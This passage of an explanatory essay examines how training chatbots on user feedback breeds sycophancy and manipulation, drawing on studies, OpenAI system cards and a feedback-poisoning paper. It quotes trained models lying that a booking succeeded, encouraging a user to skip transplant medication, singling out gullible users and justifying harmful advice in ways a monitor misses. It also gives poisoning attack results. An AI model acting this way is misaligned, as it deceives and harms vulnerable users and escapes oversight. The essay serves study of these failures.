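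The main weakness is the comparison group. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the other model because it didn't condemn them, and a tactful chatbot that raised the other person's side might have scored just as well. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

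Naveed and Fain used a gentler alternative. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions or none at all. One set told it to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic. In one study 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The researchers separately tested how often each version gave a correct answer after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The last two columns show how much higher participants in the policy study rated each version than the accuracy-first one, on five-point scales:

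| Instructions | Correct after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least, but they didn't like the sycophantic versions any more than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups. The participants never saw the accuracy test, so they didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have liked the accuracy-first version least because they found it cold.

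Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra flattery can even put people off. They gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

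The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate where a correct one existed. The more sycophantic chatbot moderated choices less, but it didn't push people significantly further apart than if they had decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82.3 per cent expected AI advice to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts they are given.

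These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study compared a different pair of behaviours. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, Naveed and Fain compared ordinary validation with frankness, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary validation with exaggerated validation. Users' approval may rise as a chatbot becomes more validating, level off near the behaviour of today's models, and fall when the flattery becomes obvious. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would then settle at the amount of flattery users like best, which may still be too much for someone who needs to be warned against signing a bad lease.

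### What OpenAI changed and what it has measured since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic created a test for sycophancy in 2022.

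OpenAI's first statement also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could help if users' regret shows up later, but HH had done well on both users' immediate preferences and their daily return. If the company measures long-term satisfaction by whether people come back, a similar model could do well on that measure too.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less sycophantic in OpenAI's own tests. According to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The comparison was with a version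 of GPT-4o that OpenAI had kept in service, so the improvement over HH was probably larger. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the change but warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

OpenAI also continued to learn from users' behaviour. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The company continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, how often they prefer a reply, and measured correctness. This continuous training applies only to the router, so a flaw in the signals can change which model answers but not how that model writes.

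Later system cards cover some of the more serious problems that sycophancy can contribute to. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, introduces tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* says these tests use conversations close to the worst case, often very long ones that already contain bad replies from older models. Their failure rates therefore don't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use, which OpenAI estimates separately using live traffic.

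Progress on these measures has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card reports results largely similar to those of GPT-5.3 Instant. Scores for emotional reliance fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the company saw no increase in undesirable replies during tests with real users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

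Those simulations measure the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that such tests check only whether the model broke a rule. A chatbot can praise a mediocre poem or a plan for a café that is likely to fail without breaking any rule about emotional dependence, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that it has stopped flattering people.

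The Astra card also describes a safer use for users' complaints. OpenAI collects past conversations in which users reported a factual error, then checks whether the new model repeats it. Because the complaints are used to test the model, it earns no reward for pleasing the users who complained.

### The users who wanted the warmer model back

Many people disliked the change to GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October 2025 Altman was ready to accommodate them. He said that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and customers could soon choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The company also had a commercial reason to respond to the complaints. That month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users,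 and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

There is a serious case for letting adults choose how a chatbot talks to them. OpenAI argued that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and that users should have more control where this is safe. People already choose which friends to confide in and how blunt they want a teacher to be. Someone who is grieving may know that they want comfort rather than analysis, and a company that overrules them is claiming to know their needs better than they do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found that about 9 per cent of the discussions it analysed raised serious concerns about sycophancy, but also that some users valued the validation and treated ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy.

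This argument assumes that people know what they have chosen, and often they don't. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants frequently described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A person who thinks they are getting an impartial opinion hasn't agreed to be flattered. Their choice can also affect someone else, such as a friend who never gets an apology. The risk is greater for people in a fragile state. The Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths, and OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. These cases don't show how often flattery causes such a crisis, but they make it hard to treat the choice as just a matter of taste.

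The argument is much stronger for tone than for substance. When Cheng and colleagues made replies friendlier without changing their verdict, participants' views of who was right didn't change significantly. A chatbot with a "friendly" setting could therefore offer the warmth that people missed and still tell them that the rent is too high. Users could also explicitly ask for one-sided feedback, such as only the strengths of a first poem. This misleads nobody if the praise is true and the user knows that the criticism is missing.

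To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to check that every personality gives the same answer to the same question. It would also have to be careful about training each personality on feedback from the users who chose it. Users who pick the friendly personality may be the most likely to reward flattery, and training on their ratings could gradually make the personalities differ in advice as well as tone.

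## Manipulation of users and shifts in what they want

A chatbot can win approval by manipulating users as well as by flattering them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to book a table for an anniversary dinner, but the restaurant's booking system is down. The chatbot satisfies the user if it reports the problem and helps them find another table. It flatters them if it praises their taste in restaurants. It manipulates them if it claims to have booked the table, or makes up a reason to doubt the restaurant so that they drop the plan.

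Manipulation here means getting a reaction from a user through a false belief, a hidden fact or a mood, in a way the user would object to if they understood it. A chatbot can do this without intending to. Flattery can be manipulative, as when false praise persuades someone to sign a bad lease.

### Why training on reactions might produce manipulation

The argument that training on user feedback leads to manipulation has five steps:

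1. Training rewards the chatbot for how the user reacts, whether or not the reply did the user any good.
2. A reply can improve that reaction by changing what the user believes or feels, or by keeping a fact from them.
3. If the chatbot occasionally writes such a reply by chance, training makes similar replies more common.
4. The conversation and any stored notes contain clues about which users respond well to such replies, so the chatbot can learn to use them only on those people.
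5. Ordinary tests use standard prompts without these clues, so they miss the behaviour.

The first step is true by design, because any company that trains on user signals is rewarding reactions. Evidence from real users supports the second. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that Claude's users gave an above-average share of thumbs-up to conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs. The remaining steps are about what training does, so testing them requires an experiment.

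### Four simulated settings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already had safety training. The set-up imitates frequent retraining on live traffic, but language models played all the users.

| Setting | Situation | What pleases the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
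|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger | Support for the harmful habit | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool always fails | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful for the first time | Having done it, because the simulation makes the experience pleasant | To leave out the risks |
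| Political questions | The user asks for the chatbot's opinion | Agreement with their ideology | To agree, however extreme the view |

Another language model generated roughly 130,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the team labeled the ten highest-rated thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, which needs only individual ratings rather than paired comparisons, and began the next round with the updated version.

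At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some cases of action advice, but within a few rounds of training harmful replies became common and grew more extreme. One simulated user was considering skipping a dose of the drug that stops their body from rejecting a transplanted organ. The trained chatbot suggested, "give yourself a little break".

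The anniversary dinner example is also based on one of the study's conversations. The booking tool returned an error and an instruction not to give false information, but the trained chatbot said it had "successfully booked a table". In other conversations it cast doubt on the plan, or ignored the error and asked for more details.

The chatbot's instructions included the words "if you don't mention the error, the user will not know". The booking results therefore show that training can reinforce a lie, but they don't show that a chatbot would work out on its own that the user wouldn't know about the error.

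### Singling out a small minority

A gameable user is someone from whom a chatbot can get positive feedback by harmful means. Every user is gameable when a booking fails and they can't see that it failed. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume the same in therapy, where many people would rate an honest reply more highly than encouragement of a habit they want to break. They therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, with stored notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The simulated ratings differed accordingly. In the overspending scenario, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their spending, while the others wanted it to tell them to stop.

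Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to treat them differently. The team showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. Both had the same history and sent the same message, but their character traits differed. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing his anger and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive. Carroll says in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that the chatbot treated the other 98 per cent of users appropriately, or much as it had before training.

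Gameable users received about as many harmful replies when they were rare as when they were common. The team's post about the experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris, for example, even if less than 5 per cent of its training data is about Paris. If the number does matter more, a very large company could collect enough examples from a tiny fraction of its users.

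The quality of the clues also matters. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by a and lowers anyone else's by b. If g is the chance that the user is gameable, the harmful reply raises the average rating when

$$g\,a > (1-g)\,b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a and b are equal, the chatbot gains from a harmful reply only when g is above 50 per cent. When 2 per cent of users are gameable, the odds that a given user is gameable are 1 to 49 before the chatbot sees any clue. A clue must therefore be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise g above 50 per cent. The notes in the experiment probably met that condition easily, because the team had asked for contrasting traits. Clues from real conversations may be much weaker.

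The team also tried other clues, with half of the users gameable. At that share, even a weak clue is enough if a and b are equal:

- **Favourite colour:** gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this even faster than the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- **Wording of the message:** without any notes, the chatbot learned quickly when the difference in wording was fairly clear. When it was subtle, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart in conversations with one reply but not in those with two.
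- **Identical openings:** the chatbot could tell users apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

The last result shows that targeting can be inaccurate, since one in five of the other users' conversations was harmful even though those users didn't reward harmful behaviour. The team expects both rates to depend on how common gameable users are, so the rates can't be applied to a population in which only 2 per cent are gameable.

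### What the standard tests missed

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Williams and colleagues report their models' scores on three public benchmarks, where lower scores are better. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's quiz answers. The second measures how much a user's stated feelings about a piece of work change the model's feedback on it. The third measures how often the model produces at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts to complete a sentence.

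| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

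The model that singled out 2 per cent of its users scored slightly better on the benchmarks than the original. The one that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before, which isn't surprising, since none of the benchmarks involves a failed booking.

Reading random conversations would catch some of this, but not reliably. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable, and one in twenty of their conversations gives the chatbot an opportunity to mislead them. Then one conversation in a thousand is of this kind, and a reviewer who reads 500 random conversations has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

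A company could instead run its safety tests with users' stored notes included in the prompt. Replying to a reader, a member of the team said this would probably be cheap enough to do regularly and would catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour. Testers would still need a range of tasks, because manipulation by leading models depends on the task, according to *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026).

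### How safety data and filtering backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from two public collections of safety data. These examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. They did improve the benchmark scores, as the table shows for therapy talk, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

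The team also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In some runs, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. No version was clearly best, and although filtering often reduced harm, it failed in two ways.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognised most harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to write them. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting nearly all of the therapy conversations. Removing every harmful example may not be enough if users also prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies. Suppose the filter rejects anything that scores above 2 for harm. Among the replies it lets through, gameable users might consistently prefer those that score 1.8 to those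 that score 1.2. No single example is seriously harmful, but together they teach the chatbot that more encouragement earns more approval, and it can then go on to write replies that score above 2.

In booking assistance and action advice, the filter missed subtler manipulation. Its instructions for bookings stated that users couldn't see errors and that hiding one was deceptive. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking instead. When one user wanted a film festival pass but worried about the subtitles, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never have found out why the chatbot had discouraged them. Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole, because each fix leaves the original incentive in place.

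Asking the model to explain itself didn't help much either. The team told the trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before each reply, which it had never done in training. It occasionally wrote that it was exploiting a user's weakness, but more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the model read in the notes that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and it wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". A monitor that looks for openly malicious plans would miss reasoning like this.

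### Objections, replies and a larger follow-up

No real person gave any feedback in these experiments. In three of the four settings, the same kind of Llama model played both chatbot and user, so the chatbot may have learned to get good feedback from Llama rather than from people. Williams and colleagues reply that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would react as the simulated ones did. They find this plausible because people like validation, judge replies before the consequences arrive and can't see everything a chatbot does. They add that an experiment on real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. This is a fair defence of the claim that manipulation can emerge, but it is little help in estimating how often it would, because real users who can be manipulated may be less consistent than simulated ones and harder to identify.

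The team also designed the feedback so that harmful replies would earn high ratings. The booking tool never works, and users who try something harmful always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. The preprint said that models "will learn" to target a minority of users, which the 2025 version softens to "can learn". The 2025 version also says that targeting depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

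An 8-billion-parameter model may also not represent larger ones, though the team got similar results from Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The team expects better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Later work only partly supports that prediction.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights on versions of three of the settings. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured selective harm, which is how much more harmful a model's replies were to gameable users than to the rest. They then correlated the models' ranking by selective harm with their rankings by size and by score on a sycophancy benchmark before training. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

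| Setting | Selective harm and model size | Selective harm and safer sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models were less likely to exploit gameable users in therapy talk but more likely to in the other two settings. To find out why, the team made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy talk only when the team also described vulnerable users explicitly and kept their writing style from giving them away. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting hints that someone wants validation.

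Safety training also reduced the harm. Two 7-billion-weight models without it became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no selective harm. But a model that behaved well at the start could still become harmful. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, all began with no selective harm in therapy conversations, yet the 4-billion-weight model ended up worse than two smaller versions.

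Eshuijs and colleagues also found that manipulation wasn't the only way to earn a high rating. In therapy talk and action advice, replies that asked the user a question tended to score better, and the larger models often earned high ratings in therapy talk with much less harm. Training on gameable feedback therefore doesn't make manipulation inevitable. However, the follow-up doesn't settle how realistic these results are, because it also used simulated users, and a second language model often disagreed with the ratings the first gave on their behalf.

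There is little direct evidence from real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators stood in for paid annotators. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't target that person's weaknesses as it could a user's.

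They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. In one case, reported in 2023, a man died by suicide after conversations on Chai's app. These cases are weak evidence that the training caused the harm. Companion apps may attract more people already in distress, and the best-of-4 method Chai described that year can make a harmful reply at most four times as likely.

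### When a system changes its own users

When a chatbot falsely tells a user that it has booked a table for dinner, it changes what the user believes but not what they want. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, which changes people more deeply, for instance by altering their preferences or values. Tampering would probably take longer, and a test on single conversations couldn't detect it.

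*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a content recommender whose success depends on predicting what users will click. The system can improve by making better predictions, or because its recommendations change its audience in a way that makes the remaining clicks easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own predictions or behaviour.

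They call an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that a change in the training method can reveal it. Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot over four weeks:

| Share of replies that users like | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Version B | 68% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 71.8% |

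Version B's replies are less popular at first, but they gradually change what its users like. Training that rewards each reply only for the immediate reaction wouldn't favour B, because it doesn't credit earlier replies for the later gains in popularity they cause. B would do better in a month-long A/B test. A company that trains on immediate reactions but chooses its releases by a long test could therefore select chatbots that change their users, although nobody had set that as a goal.

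Krueger and colleagues argue that designers should control which incentives a system responds to, since this can discourage a whole class of manipulative strategies without anyone having to list them. Rewarding only immediate reactions is one way to discourage a system from changing users slowly, but it doesn't prevent quick deception, because the false bookings earned their reward within the same conversation. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns, harm didn't increase significantly, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

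### Which preferences should count?

If a chatbot can change what people want, it isn't clear whose approval it should earn: the person's before the change or after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem mathematically. The standard model of step-by-step decisions, a Markov decision process, has one fixed function that scores every step. Theirs has a whole family of them:

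$$R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the current situation, $a_t$ is the system's action, $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so the same step can score well under one set of preferences and badly under another.

Suppose someone who likes spending evenings with friends starts using a companion chatbot, and after several months prefers to stay in and talk to it. They might score the two ways of spending an evening like this:

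| | Preferences before | Preferences after |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with friends | 8 | 4 |
| Evenings with the chatbot | 3 | 9 |

If training rewards the user's reaction at the time, and changing what the user wants would raise their rating from 8 to 9, the chatbot eventually does best by causing that change. The user will sincerely report being happy, so more accurate feedback won't reveal a problem.

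Judging a chatbot by a user's earlier preferences would protect this person's friendships, but it would also count against one that helped someone who hated exercise come to enjoy it. Judging by the later preferences would favour whatever change made people easiest to please. Allowing only changes that both sets of preferences support would be safer, but it would rule out many changes that people are later glad of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and conclude that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

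### When dissatisfied users leave

Feedback can also improve without anyone changing their mind, if users who dislike the chatbot leave faster than those who like it. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each rate it once a month. Group A has 600 people who enjoy its gushing style, and 80 per cent of them give it a thumbs-up. Group B has 400 people who find the style tiresome, and only 40 per cent of them give it a thumbs-up. Each month, 5 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B leave. Nobody new joins, and the chatbot stays the same.

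| Month | Group A | Group B | Thumbs-up rate | Number of thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 64.0% | 640 |
| 2 | 570 | 240 | 68.1% | 552 |
| 3 | 542 | 144 | 71.6% | 491 |
| 4 | 514 | 86 | 74.2% | 446 |
| 5 | 489 | 52 | 76.2% | 412 |

The approval rate rises by 12 percentage points, but no user likes the chatbot more than they did at the start, and nearly half of the original users have left.

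If the company also trains on these ratings, losing group B can change how the chatbot behaves. Suppose an even more gushing version would raise approval by 2 points in group A and lower it by 5 in group B. In the first month, it would lower the overall rate by 0.8 points, so the company would reject it. In the third month, group B falls below two-sevenths of users, and the same version would raise the overall rate. By the fifth month, it would raise it by 1.3 points. Releasing it might then drive away more of group B, which would make the next such change score even better.

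New users would slow this down and make it harder to notice in the overall figures. The company could detect it by following everyone who joined in a given month, including those who later leave. Of the original 1,000 users, 64 per cent were present and satisfied in the first month, but only 41 per cent in the fifth. Tracking retention would also reveal the losses, but average retention could hide them if one group became so attached that its members almost never left.

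### What the OpenAI and MIT studies measured

Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how ChatGPT affects its users over time. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users about how they saw the chatbot. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

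This means an average over all users could hide a serious effect on a few. It doesn't show that those few are gameable, since someone can talk to a chatbot about their feelings and still dislike being flattered or misled. But the two groups may overlap. Meta's gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional conversations are probably most common.

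The researchers also ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days under different settings. Because people were assigned at random, differences between the groups are likely to come from the settings rather than from who was in each group. Talking to the chatbot by voice had mixed effects, which varied with people's emotional state at the start and their total time using it.

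People who used ChatGPT more also had worse outcomes on average, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it. Suppose lonely people use a chatbot for 30 minutes a day and everyone else uses it for 10, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The heaviest users will still be the loneliest. Alternatively, heavy use may cause harm, or loneliness and heavy use may increase each other. The finding that the effects of voice varied with total use has the same weakness, because people weren't randomly assigned to be heavy or light users.

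Phang and colleagues studied the effects of using ChatGPT, not of training it on users' reactions. To measure the effects of that training, a company could randomly assign people to one of two chatbots that differ only in whether they were trained on users' reactions. It would need to follow both groups for months and keep surveying the people who stopped using the chatbot. It would also need to ask about their relationships and beliefs as well as their satisfaction, because a chatbot that had changed what its users wanted could get excellent ratings from them.

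## Whose feedback shapes the model, and on what terms

Training data built from users' reactions leaves out people who have left and people who stay but never react. In BlenderBot 3's first months, 69 per cent of users never pressed a thumbs button, but they still got whatever model the other 31 per cent helped to train.

### How a minority can outvote everyone else

Suppose a chatbot has two groups of users, and every user receives the same number of replies. Group A makes up 90 per cent of users and reacts to 0.5 per cent of the replies it receives. Group B makes up 10 per cent and reacts to 10 per cent of its replies. Of every 100,000 replies, group A receives 90,000 and reacts to 450, while group B receives 10,000 and reacts to 1,000. A tenth of the users therefore provide 69 per cent of the feedback.

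The company tries a plain version of the chatbot and a gushing one. Within each group, the people who react have the same tastes as those who don't:

| Share who like the replies | Group A | Group B | All users | All reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 80% | 50% | 77% | 59% |
| Gushing version | 60% | 90% | 63% | 81% |

The plain version is better for most people, but the company sees only the last column and so chooses the gushing one, even though nobody has lied or organised a campaign. Gushing lowers approval by 20 points in group A and raises it by 40 in group B, so the gushing version scores higher overall once group B supplies more than a third of the reactions. In this example group B reacts 20 times as often as group A, but anything above 4.5 times would be enough.

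If the two groups write differently, a reward model can soften the effect by learning to score plain replies higher in conversations that look like group A's. That doesn't help when the groups send similar messages, or when the company uses total reactions to pick one version for everybody.

### Who presses the buttons

OpenAI doesn't publish how many people rate ChatGPT's replies or who they are. To learn more, *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both links were fairly weak. About a third of the 78 respondents who hadn't given feedback through the interface didn't know they could.

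The survey can't show how common feedback is, because the researchers sought out people who had given it. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63 per cent were men, and the researchers warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users.

Logs from Google's internal coding assistant are less detailed but more reliable. Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings in about 120 of 6,300 conversations. Even if each rated conversation came from a different developer, roughly two thirds of the 372 developers rated nothing in nine weeks.

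Some kinds of conversation also draw far more reactions than others. Han and colleagues observed that hearts on Meta AI cluster in recommendations, personal writing and what they call "AI bonding". Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Within a conversation, users often ignored a clarifying question and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer, so training on those reactions pushed a model towards long answers and away from questions.

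The mix of people giving feedback can change even if nobody's behaviour does. Suppose a company gets 1,000 reactions a month, of which 600 are complaints about basic failures and 50 come from people in distress. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the share from people in distress rises from 5 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Sharma and colleagues suggest something like this as one explanation for a trend in ratings of Claude. Between late 2024 and late 2025, signs of vulnerability increased among users who gave feedback, as did the share of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They can't tell whether different people had begun giving feedback or users had become more willing to disclose their problems. A company that trains on such ratings would give distressed users growing influence over how the chatbot behaves, at a time when their approval may be a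 poor guide to what helps them.

### Correcting for the people who don't click

Survey researchers have a standard remedy, which is to estimate opinion within each group and then weight the groups by their true size. If $\pi_c$ is group c's share of all replies and $q_c$ is the share of that group's replies that satisfy people, overall satisfaction is

$$\bar{Q} = \sum_c \pi_c\, q_c$$

For the plain version above, this gives 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77, the correct answer. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) apply the idea to chatbots, with groups based on conversation topic. They cite one deployed system where quality was 34 per cent according to the raw feedback and 83 per cent after correction. The higher figure is itself an estimate, and comes from an earlier description of their own method.

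Weighting works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within a group are equally likely to react, and they usually aren't. Suppose 1,000 replies on one topic receive 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. If 500 of the replies were good, 2 per cent of satisfied users and 4 per cent of dissatisfied users clicked. If 800 were good, the rates were 1.25 and 10 per cent. Both explanations fit the data, and collecting more clicks won't show which is right.

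Morandi and Viswanathan simulated which users would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. Raw feedback missed the true average by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method came within 4 to 13 points when they gave it rough information about how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber them. Without that information, the statistical models missed by 22 to 33 points, little better than raw feedback.

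A company could use the same weights in training. In the two-group example, each reaction from group A would count 20 times as much as one from group B. This would make the data noisier. By the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 1,450 reactions would be equivalent to only about 550 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't recover the views of users who never react. A small survey of randomly chosen users would probably help more than a cleverer correction, because the company would at least learn how far the users who react differ from everyone else.

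### Users who vote dishonestly

Feedback poisoning means giving dishonest feedback in order to change how a model behaves for everyone. In a famous early case, users corrupted a chatbot without using ratings. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Some of the worst posts were simply words that people had told Tay to repeat. The public could watch that attack as it happened, whereas false ratings take effect only when the company next trains on them. They can then change what the chatbot tells other users.

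In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this. They trained two small open models, with about 7 billion weights each, offline on a mixture of normal and dishonest feedback. Their main results are for one of these models, Zephyr-7B.

To measure the most that poisoning could achieve, they first let the attacker write false replies into the training data and label them as good, which no user of a real chatbot can do. With 10 per cent of 2,000 training examples poisoned, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers.

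In the other tests, the attacker had only what any user has. They could choose what to ask and how to vote, but the model wrote every reply. The poisoned share was again 10 per cent of 2,000 examples:

| False or harmful content | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented creatures | 51–65%, up from 5% | Almost no effect |
| Fake financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Almost no effect |
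| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

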